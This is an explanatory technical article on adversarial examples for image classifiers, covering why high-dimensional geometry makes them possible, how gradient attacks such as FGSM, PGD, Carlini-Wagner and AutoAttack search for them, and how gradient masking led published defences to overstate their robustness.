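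To see why the extra directions matter, suppose one input value is zero in every training image. The weights that multiply this value then have zero gradient, so training leaves them at their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. The network's output still changes if an attacker changes the value. With m such inputs, a perturbation that coordinates changes to all of them has about √m times the effect of one with the same l_2 norm that changes a single input.

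Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied the codimension of a dataset made of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, lying in a plane inside a space of up to several hundred dimensions. Adding dimensions did not change the classification problem, and the training set covered both circles densely. Averaged over 20 retrainings, the networks' robustness fell steadily as the codimension grew.

The team also measured whether FGSM perturbations pointed away from the circles or along them. The shares within 10 degrees of pointing straight away were 88%, 97%, 96% and 93% in codimensions 1, 10, 100 and 500. The first two figures are informative because only 11% and 41% of random directions would be that close. But about 92% of random directions would be that close in codimension 100, and nearly all would be in codimension 500. The angles in high codimension are therefore weak evidence of what the attack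 exploits, and the measured fall in robustness is better evidence for the account.

High codimension does not make every classifier fragile. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, had essentially perfect accuracy on the adversarial examples made for the networks. Moving a point off the plane by a distance h adds h² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one doesn't change. The vulnerability comes from how a trained network extrapolates beyond the data.

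### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Theorems about spheres and boxes would make adversarial examples unavoidable for photographs only if photographs met their assumptions at small radii, and there is good reason to think they do not. Even a mild restriction on the data removes the guarantee. Suppose the images of one class use only the darker half of the range for every pixel value and are otherwise spread evenly. Their density U_c is then 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the l_2 theorem guarantees nothing below a radius of about 18, far above the standard l_2 radius of 0.5. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is below one half is very robust for this class, because a typical image lies at an l_2 distance of almost 14 from the boundary.

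Human vision gives another reason to think the theorems do not apply to photographs at the standard radii. The theorems cover every rule that assigns labels to pictures, including the one people use, and they count any change of label as an adversarial example, even if the correct label has changed. If they applied at these radii, nearly every picture of a cat would have a close neighbour that people would not call a cat. But people nearly always give the same label after changes this small, so real classes must be too concentrated for the theorems to apply.

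Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that real images might lie on thin surfaces, where the density is infinite. They proposed thickening the surface by adding a little noise to every pixel, then applying the theorem to the thickened data. The density is then finite but still enormous. With noise of up to 8/255 per value, the theorem guarantees nothing below a radius of about 36, even for a class of 10¹⁰⁰ images whose noisy copies never overlap.

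Their stronger reply comes from experiments on MNIST digits, which they enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the l_2 radius at which errors become unavoidable, so the extra dimensions create no new weakness relative to the size of the image. The measured robustness curves stretched as predicted when the networks were adversarially trained. Among networks trained without it, those trained on larger digits were much easier to fool, which the team attributes to the training process.

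Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, and suggest that the limit on robustness is lower for complex images. But the comparison cannot show whether the limit is lower or the learning problem is harder, since either would make trained networks more fragile. They consider it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

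Gilmer and colleagues tested how far errors can lie from MNIST images at a given error rate. Using the direction in which the images vary most, they constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the images but lay an average of 6.59 from a random one. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than its error rate required. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if a stricter limit on this distance does hold for real images, robustness would still be possible but would require lower test error.

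The progress on CIFAR-10 is also evidence against an unavoidable limit at the standard radius. If nearly every image had to have an error within 8/255, no network could reach a robust accuracy of 75.28% unless AutoAttack were missing most of the errors. Geometry explains how very rare errors can lie close to nearly every image, but in ordinary networks this seems to happen mainly because training does little to constrain the network's outputs away from typical data.

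### Isolated pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of adversarial examples to the rational numbers cannot be literally true of an ordinary network. The network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if the correct label leads by some margin, it still leads throughout a small ball around the image. That ball contains no adversarial examples, whereas every interval of the number line contains rational numbers. By the same argument, an adversarial example has a small ball of other errors around it unless it lies exactly on the boundary. A weaker version of the suggestion remains possible, in which each image has small, separate pockets of errors a short distance away.

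Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples can exist without such pockets. They tested softmax regression, a linear model that computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest sum. Its boundaries are flat and each label occupies a single convex region, so its errors cannot be scattered pockets. FGSM still fooled the model on 99.9% of MNIST test images.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggests that deep networks behave much like linear models because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. In the paper's tests, one FGSM step produced an error rate of 87.15% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The gradient describes only how the loss changes at the image itself. If the errors were in small pockets further away, the gradient would not be especially likely to point at one, and a single step of fixed length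 would usually miss.

But near-linear behaviour is not the only possible source of errors, since Gilmer's squaring network has a curved boundary and still has adversarial examples close to typical points. The success of one-step attacks is evidence only that the loss keeps rising in roughly the same direction from the image to an error. There may also be other pockets of errors elsewhere in the ball, because an attack can succeed without finding them.

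### Attacks confined to random directions

A sharper test restricts the attack to a few random directions. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran PGD with the perturbation confined to a random subspace, the set of all combinations of some randomly chosen directions. In one version, the attack could change only a random set of pixel values, chosen anew for each image. They tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 10,000 validation images for ImageNet. The attack's success dropped significantly only when it controlled fewer than about 10% of the dimensions.

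Small pockets would be very hard to hit this way. Suppose a round pocket is centred at distance D from the image. A random subspace through the image with a tenth of the dimensions typically passes the centre at a distance of √0.9·D, or about 0.95D, so it misses the pocket unless the pocket's radius is at least that large. The attacks could still succeed if the ball held an enormous number of small pockets, but the way success depended on the ball's radius makes this unlikely.

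For a subspace with m of the n dimensions, Godfrey and colleagues found that the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Here p is the number in the l_p norm. For l_infinity, q is 1, so an attack on a tenth of the pixel values needs ten times the radius of an attack on all of them. For l_2, q is 2, so it needs √10 (about 3.2) times the radius, which matches the √(n/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues. After this rescaling, the curves of success against radius for different m were nearly identical.

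A linear model predicts this behaviour. Under an l_infinity bound, the largest possible shift in its score is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels the attack can change, and a random tenth of the pixels has about a tenth of the total over all pixels. The rule works less well for l_1. The best l_1 attack on a linear model changes only the most sensitive pixel available, so success depends on whether the random selection includes a highly sensitive pixel.

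The agreement across three datasets is good evidence that the errors attacks usually find lie beyond a fairly smooth, roughly flat boundary. The success rates also include images the network misclassified before the attack (about 27% for ImageNet), but this does not affect how closely the curves match.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves more generally when perturbations within a small subspace are enough to fool a network. The network's gradient has to be strong and fairly steady around the image, and enough of it has to lie within the subspace. A well-chosen subspace can capture far more of the gradient than a random one of the same size. In a test on distinguishing the digits 0 and 8, the fooling rates in random subspaces were consistent with the paper's theoretical minimum.

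Dohmatob and colleagues cite the SimBA attack as a practical example. On ImageNet, it changes as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 input values, chosen at random, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. If the boundary were flat, changing only these values would require an l_2 perturbation about 9.5 times as long as the shortest one that crosses it, which is still small when the boundary is very close.

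### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change to the pixels that fools a network on many different images. It can work only if the boundaries near many images face in similar directions. If every image had its own randomly placed pockets of misclassified points, a direction that worked for one image would not work for the next.

Dohmatob and colleagues looked for such a shared direction by computing the gradient at 1,000 examples and finding the direction in which the gradients varied most. This direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other, in both trained and partly random networks. When they moved separate test examples along it, the fooling rate rose rapidly with distance. The attacker could choose the sign and length of the move for each image, which is slightly easier than using one fixed perturbation, and the tasks had only two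 classes. Still, a shared direction is hard to explain if the misclassified images lie in unrelated pockets.

They also proved that universal perturbations exist when a class fills a bounded region evenly and everything outside the region has the other label. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, moving every point by 0.3 in one fixed direction pushes at least 99.98% of them out. A typical point is near the surface, and the line from the centre to it is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the move, so the point moves sideways and out of the ball.

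In that setting, any random direction works, so random noise of the same length would also fool the classifier. Image classifiers behave very differently under noise, so this theorem probably does not explain their universal perturbations. The shared gradient direction is a more plausible cause.

### Large regions that fill almost none of the space

Misclassified regions can be broad and still be missed by random sampling. In the two-sphere experiment, Gilmer and colleagues cut a flat slice through the space along two perpendicular adversarial directions. The network misclassified the entire circle where this slice met the outer sphere, even though it had made no errors on ten million random points from that sphere.

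For an exact example, suppose 250 of the 500 coefficients in the ellipsoid model are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.6. The classifier gets every point on the outer sphere right. On the inner sphere, it misclassifies a point when more than 80% of the point's squared length lies along the axes with coefficient 1.1. A typical point has 50% there, and the nearest error is about 0.32 away. The errors form one connected region that contains a complete sphere of 249 dimensions but covers less than 10⁻²⁴ of the inner sphere.

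The same is true inside a norm ball. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, within an l_2 ball of radius ε centred on the image. A unit direction reaches the boundary within the ball only if its component straight towards the boundary is at least r/ε. The squares of these components add up to at most 1 over any set of mutually perpendicular directions, so up to (ε/r)² such directions can each lead to an error. For r = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 25. The region beyond the boundary is connected and extends in every dimension, but by the earlier bound it fills at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of the ball for a CIFAR-10 image.

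## How gradient attacks search the ball

A gradient attack can often reach a region of adversarial examples in the ball in one step, although random samples almost never land there.

### What one gradient is worth

Backpropagation computes all n slopes in the gradient together. It runs the network as usual (a forward pass), then goes back through the layers from the loss to the pixels, combining the layers' slopes by the chain rule. This backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes, however many input values there are. Measuring the slopes one at a time, by raising each input value slightly and running the network again, would take 3,073 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image.

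For a linear model with Gaussian weights, a single gradient is enough to compute the worst point in the l_infinity box. That point changes the output by 77 standard deviations, measured over random points in the box. The best of 2,000 random samples typically reaches 3.4 standard deviations, and the best of a million reaches 4.9, or 6% of the maximum. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient has this advantage only over distances where the slopes at the image still apply.

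### The first attack: box-constrained L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that gives an image a chosen wrong label t. They wanted to minimise ‖δ‖₂ while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1 and making the classifier return t. The last condition is awkward for an optimiser because it either holds or fails, with no slope in between. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

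$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

The loss uses the wrong label t, so a lower loss means that the network is closer to predicting t. The optimiser, L-BFGS, estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients to choose better steps. A high value of c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the label unchanged, while a low value allows a larger perturbation that changes the label to t. The attack therefore repeats the minimisation for different values of c.

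This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex. For neural networks it only approximates the minimum, and it is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it took too much computation to be practical inside a training loop, and they proposed a much faster attack.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

FGSM treats the loss as linear around the image and moves every input value as far as the l_infinity limit allows, in the direction of its slope:

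$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The step ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, has a predicted rise in the loss of ε‖g‖₁. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this step is exactly the worst perturbation in the l_∞ ball of radius ε. For a deep network, it is a guess based on the gradient at one point.

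Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared one-step and many-step gradient attacks on an ImageNet network in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. When any wrong label counted as success, both attacks succeeded on all images, with the same average l_infinity perturbation size of 0.004, about one grey level. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, one step succeeded on 2% of images, even though they tried different step lengths, while many small steps succeeded on 99%. The nearest boundary is usually close enough for the initial gradient to lead across it, but the region of one particular label among 1,000 can be much further away, and the gradient changes along the way.

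### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD starts at a random point in the ball, takes a short step, and computes a new gradient where it lands. After each step it returns to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it. In the l_infinity form that Mądry and colleagues used, one update is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\Big)$$

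where α is the step size and Π_ε is the projection back to the ball. Running the attack again from another random point is a restart.

The sign function is specific to l_infinity. For any norm, the steepest step is the step s of size α, measured in that norm, with the largest predicted rise g·s (the sum of g_i·s_i over all input values). The last column below gives the steepest step for each norm when the gradient is (4, 1) and α = 3.

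| Norm | Steepest step | Predicted rise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | move every value by α, in the direction of its slope | α‖g‖₁ | (3, 3), rise 15 |
| l_2 | move a distance α straight along the gradient | α‖g‖₂ | (2.91, 0.73), rise 12.4 |
| l_1 | put the whole step into the value with the steepest slope | α‖g‖_∞ | (3, 0), rise 12 |

The projection depends on the norm too. For l_infinity, it clips each coordinate of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε. For l_2, it scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. For l_1, it reduces the size of every coordinate by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes sum to ε.

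### Two steps by hand

Consider a picture with two mid-grey pixels and a perturbation (a, b) measured in grey levels, with ε = 4 and α = 3. Let the loss be the network's score for the wrong label minus its score for the correct one, so that the network errs when the loss is positive. Suppose that

$$M(a,b) = 4a + b - ab - 10$$

The slopes are 4 − b for the first pixel and 1 − a for the second. At the original image the loss is −10 and the gradient is (4, 1), so both pixels should go up. FGSM moves them by the full 4 levels to (4, 4), where the loss is −6, and the network still gives the correct answer.

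Starting from the same point for simplicity, PGD first moves to (3, 3), where the loss is −4 and the gradient is (1, −2). Brightening the second pixel raised the loss at first but now lowers it, so the second step goes to (6, 0). This point is outside the box, so the projection brings the first pixel back to 4. At (4, 0) the loss is 6, and PGD has found an adversarial example that FGSM missed. Two more steps take it to (4, −4), where the loss is 18, the highest value in the box.

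On real networks, the extra steps matter most after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at the standard radius. Seven PGD steps of two grey levels each lowered this to 50.0%, and twenty steps lowered it to 45.8%.

### Why l_0 and l_1 searches are harder

The number of changed pixels stays constant under almost any small adjustment to a perturbation, so it has no useful gradient. An l_0 attack also has to select which pixels to change, and there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

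Carlini and Wagner's l_0 attack chooses which pixels to change by elimination. It first finds an adversarial example with an l_2 search that may change every pixel. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributed, and fixes the least useful pixel at its original value. It repeats the search on the remaining pixels until it can't find an adversarial example. Fixing the pixel with the smallest change instead led to perturbations with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

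Under l_1 the slopes are usable, but the steepest step changes only one value. If the total budget is 12 and no value can change by more than 1, the attack has to change at least 12 values to use the full budget. Computing a new gradient for each value is slow, and each change is so large that the other slopes may no longer apply. Practical attacks therefore often change several of the values with the steepest slopes at once.

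Limits on pixel values can also keep an attack from using its full l_1 budget. When the attack projects a perturbation onto the l_1 ball and then clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, the clipping can remove part of the change. Under l_infinity, the two limits combine into a smaller box, so one clipping operation enforces both.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty form of the L-BFGS attack but replaced its loss. Let Z_i be the network's output score for label i, before the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. For a target label t, they used

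$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, this function is positive until the target's score reaches the highest other score, and zero after that. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target's score exceeds the highest other score by κ. The l_2 version minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ).

Scores work better than probabilities because softmax flattens out when the network is confident. If the correct label has a probability of 0.999999, the slope of its cross-entropy with respect to the scores is about a millionth. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. No fixed c suits both places, because a value high enough to start the search is far too high later on, when the size of the perturbation has almost no influence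 and the search moves toward the nearest easy error.

One study compared seven objective functions on 1,000 handwritten-digit images with random target labels. Attacks using the difference between class scores succeeded on every image, with an average l_2 distance of 3.47. Attacks using the same difference computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44%. Cross-entropy attacks also succeeded on every image, but with a larger average distance of 4.35.

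Clipping pixel values to their allowed range can leave the search stuck where the gradient is zero. To avoid this, the attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w_i) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w_i without limits. It also starts from several random points near the image.

The l_0 and l_2 attacks found perturbations 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier methods did. The l_infinity attack improved less. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, its perturbations had an average size of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for repeated FGSM steps, which ran about ten times faster. One reason may be that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so very small gradients don't weaken it unless they are rounded to zero, as happens with some defences.

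### Why a local search could fail

The loss of a neural network is not concave in the input, so PGD can stop at a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in the ball. If the loss were concave, every local maximum in the ball would be a global maximum, and PGD with well-chosen step sizes would always reach one.

The two-pixel example has such a trap. Starting from (−3, 2), the gradient is (2, 4), so PGD steps to (0, 5) and the projection returns it to (0, 4). There the gradient is zero for the first pixel and points out of the box for the second, so PGD stays at a loss of −6 and finds no error, although the maximum in the box is 18. About 9% of starting points in this box lead to the same edge. With two random starts, at least one avoids it 99% of the time.

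Mądry and colleagues tested whether real networks have many traps of this kind. For five example images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l_infinity ball until the loss stopped rising. They tested networks with and without adversarial training, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. PGD would have found a much higher maximum with 95% probability if even 3 in 100,000 starting points led to it. The test could have missed maxima that attract far fewer, and five images is a small sample.

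The runs reached similar losses at different maxima. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles to each other. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. If the loss were linear across the ball, every run would have ended at the same corner. So the gradient at the image can be good enough to reach an error even when it describes the rest of the ball poorly. Some adversarial perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient at the image.

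Adversarial training greatly lowered the final losses, so small differences between maxima matter more. With two labels, a probability of 0.51 for the correct one gives a loss of 0.67, and a probability of 0.49 gives 0.71, but only the second is an error. On an ordinary network, almost every maximum is far above the loss at which errors begin, so one start is enough. On an adversarially trained network, many maxima are close to that threshold, and a restart can determine whether the attack finds an error.

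In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, their adversarially trained network had 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 90.4% under 40 steps from each of 20 starting points. Increasing the steps from 40 to 100 for each of the 20 points lowered accuracy only to 89.3%.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar pattern for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. An attack with 100 steps and no restarts reduced its accuracy from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, an outside evaluator measured 52.9% on 1,000 of the test images. The standard error for that sample size is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The attack with restarts used 100,000 gradients per image to find errors on about 4% more of the images.

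Restarts also help attacks succeed on newer model designs. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared standard image transformers with versions that use differential attention. Three random starts per image increased the attack's success rate on all four datasets but did not change which design was more vulnerable.

### When one step is provably enough

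Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough when the network's weights are random. Their network has n inputs, one hidden layer of k neurons and a single output, whose sign is the label:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

Each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, each w_j is a Gaussian vector of length about 1, and ψ is the non-linear activation function. The input has length √n.

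With this scaling, the output and its gradient typically both have size about 1. If the gradient stays the same, a step of length about 1 along it, in the direction that pushes the output toward zero, is enough to flip the output's sign. This step is only about 1/√n of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5, that is an l_2 distance of about 0.5, up to a constant factor.

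The main step in the proof shows that the gradient hardly changes over that distance. Each neuron curves the function only along its own weight vector, and because these vectors point in different directions and the neurons have random signs, the curvature mostly cancels. For a smooth activation, the gradient changes by only about 1/√n per unit of distance, up to logarithmic factors, even in the direction where it changes fastest. The function is therefore almost linear on the scale of the attack, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested for trained networks.

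*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a broader class of activations. The theorem for smooth activations allows almost any width k that is less than exponential in n. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, and the proof needs k to be somewhat larger than n. With ReLU, a single direction that doesn't depend on the input also works, making it a universal perturbation.

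*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved that one step also flips the output of deeper random networks, as long as the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The perturbation is again about 1/√n of the input's length, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth. The proof requires the narrowest layer's width to exceed (log m)^240 or a higher power of log m, where m is the width of the widest layer. No practical network meets this condition, so the theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit.

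Depth has to be limited. Bartlett and colleagues showed that if the number of layers grows as a power of n, a random ReLU network can be so close to constant that no small change to the input flips its output.

These theorems cover networks before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. The high error rates under FGSM suggest that normally trained networks often do, at least as far as the nearest decision boundary. Adversarially trained networks differ, since FGSM's single step misses many errors that PGD finds.

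### AutoAttack

PGD's success depends on its step size, its loss and the number of restarts, and a poor choice can make a network look more robust than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of APGD, or Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The first version maximises cross-entropy. The second tries nine wrong labels in turn, using a loss called the difference of logits ratio, which divides a difference between two scores by the spread among the highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so it still provides a direction when a network's scores are so large that cross-entropy has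 almost no gradient.

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error instead of the highest loss at a fixed radius. It approximates the decision boundary as flat, moves towards the nearest point on it, and steps back towards the original image after crossing it. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) begin each restart at half the distance from the original image to the best adversarial example so far. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

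Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. This is usually less efficient than following a gradient, but it can succeed where the gradient is zero or misleading.

### How much success each gradient buys

New attacks often look better than old ones because their designers allow them more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limited each of 102 implementations of 20 attacks to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some ordinary and some robust.

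Their measure, optimality, compares each attack's perturbations with the smallest that any attack found for each image. An attack that always matched the smallest would score 100%, and one that found no errors within the range would score 0%. The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The one-step figures come from the weakest of several similar implementations, and σ-zero is an attack designed for l_0.

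| Norm | Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| l_infinity | FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| l_2 | APGD | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| l_2 | one gradient step | 37.9% | 41 | 20 |
| l_1 | APGD | 90.9% | 775 | 755 |
| l_1 | one gradient step | 28.0% | 40 | 20 |
| l_0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 999 | 999 |
| l_0 | PGD | 66.7% | 919 | 901 |

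The one-step attacks use more than one pass because the benchmark repeats them at different radii to find the smallest that works. Under l_infinity, FGSM gets almost two thirds of APGD's score with about a twenty-fifth of the passes. Getting the rest takes many more passes, but it matters when measuring a network's robustness. Under l_0, σ-zero and PGD used similar numbers of passes, so the difference of more than 30 points comes from the method.

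Nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size does not determine the step length. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. Momentum and other more elaborate optimisers appeared only occasionally. No attack scored 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several.

Restarts did not always help under a fixed budget. One software library ran APGD from five starting points instead of one, and its l_1 score on CIFAR-10 was about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues explain that the extra runs used up the passes before the attack could try smaller radii. The gains that Mądry and colleagues saw from restarts are consistent with this, because their attack stayed at one radius and each restart added to the total budget.

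Two versions of the same attack can give very different results. On ImageNet under l_infinity, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss, while the other used the difference of logits ratio. This difference in loss is a likely cause, but probably not the only one, because the two versions performed about equally on CIFAR-10.

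## Why a failed search does not prove that an image is safe

An adversarial example proves that a network makes an error near an image, but a failed attack does not prove that there are no errors, because it may have missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

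If an image counts as robust only when every attack on it fails, running another attack on a fixed network can lower the measured robust accuracy but cannot raise it. Suppose one attack fools the network on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 21 to 60. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%.

### Gradient masking on a single pixel

Under gradient masking, the loss gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples, though they still exist. A single pixel is enough to show how this happens. Let a be the change to that pixel in grey levels, with ε = 8, and let M(a) be the score for the wrong label minus the score for the correct one, so the network errs when M is positive. If M(a) = a − 6, the slope is 1 everywhere, and PGD with steps of one grey level climbs from 0 to 8 and finds an error on the way. Now add a ripple:

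$$M(a) = a - 6 + 2\sin(\pi a)$$

At a = 0 the slope is about 7.3, so PGD steps up to 1. The slope there is about −5.3, so it steps back to 0, and it alternates between these two points forever. It never reaches a value of M above −5, although the network is wrong on an eighth of the interval from −8 to 8. Twenty random samples from this interval would find an error 93% of the time. PGD would also succeed with steps of two grey levels, because it would land on 2, 4, 6 and 8, where the slope is positive.

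A jagged loss surface like this one is only one cause of masking. The loss can also be flat, for example when a network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. An operation with no useful derivative can also cause masking. If the classifier rounds a to the nearest multiple of 4 before computing a − 6, M becomes a staircase with zero slope on each stair. A gradient attack then stays at 0, even though the classifier rounds 7 up to 8 and misclassifies it.

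Randomness has a similar effect. If the classifier shifts the ripple sideways by a random amount on each run, about 45% of the gradients at any point will point away from the error, although the average slope is still 1.

Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each kind of masking they found:

- For steps without a useful derivative, the attack runs the real classifier forwards but computes the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had replaced the awkward step. In the rounding example, it treats the rounding as if it left a unchanged, gets a slope of 1 and climbs to 8. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
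- For randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many runs, a method called Expectation over Transformation. With 100 runs per step, the average slope in the example has the wrong sign only about 1% of the time.
- Some defences pass the image through a long chain of network evaluations, and multiplying the slopes along the chain makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attack then searches only among images that the chain leaves unchanged, so it doesn't need the chain's gradient.

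"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five signs that an attack is failing because of gradient masking: one-step attacks do better than many-step attacks; attacks that don't use the network's gradient do better than attacks that do; random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses; a larger radius doesn't raise the success rate; and an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

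Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust an evaluation, but their absence is only weak evidence that the evaluation is reliable. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, since gradient masking can occur without the usual signs.

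### Re-tests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but had no certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits stated in each original paper. The table gives the results for four of the defences, including two versions of one.

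| Defence | Images | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, so the loss changes in steps as the pixel values change. The new attack replaced these steps with a ramp when computing gradients. Under this attack, a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to the weak attack used during training, which had not prepared the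 network for a stronger one. In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%, a warning sign that the direct attack was missing adversarial examples.

Attackers broke random resizing and padding by averaging the gradient over random draws, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical images before classification. Attackers got a good enough gradient by treating this step as if it did nothing.

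The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. The re-test found no reason to lower the claims made for them, and Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

An attack can also work without computing gradients. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). This method randomly moves every pixel up or down by a small amount, measures the loss, measures it again with every change reversed, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many estimates before each step. On the rippled curve, comparing the points one grey level to either side gives a slope of exactly 1, because the ripple cancels. The attack lowered the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

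Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

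Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to automate as much of the evaluation as they could. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. Individual attacks failed badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well on the models they tried.

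A fixed set of attacks catches common mistakes with little effort and makes results comparable, but withstanding those attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness when a defence has an unusual design.

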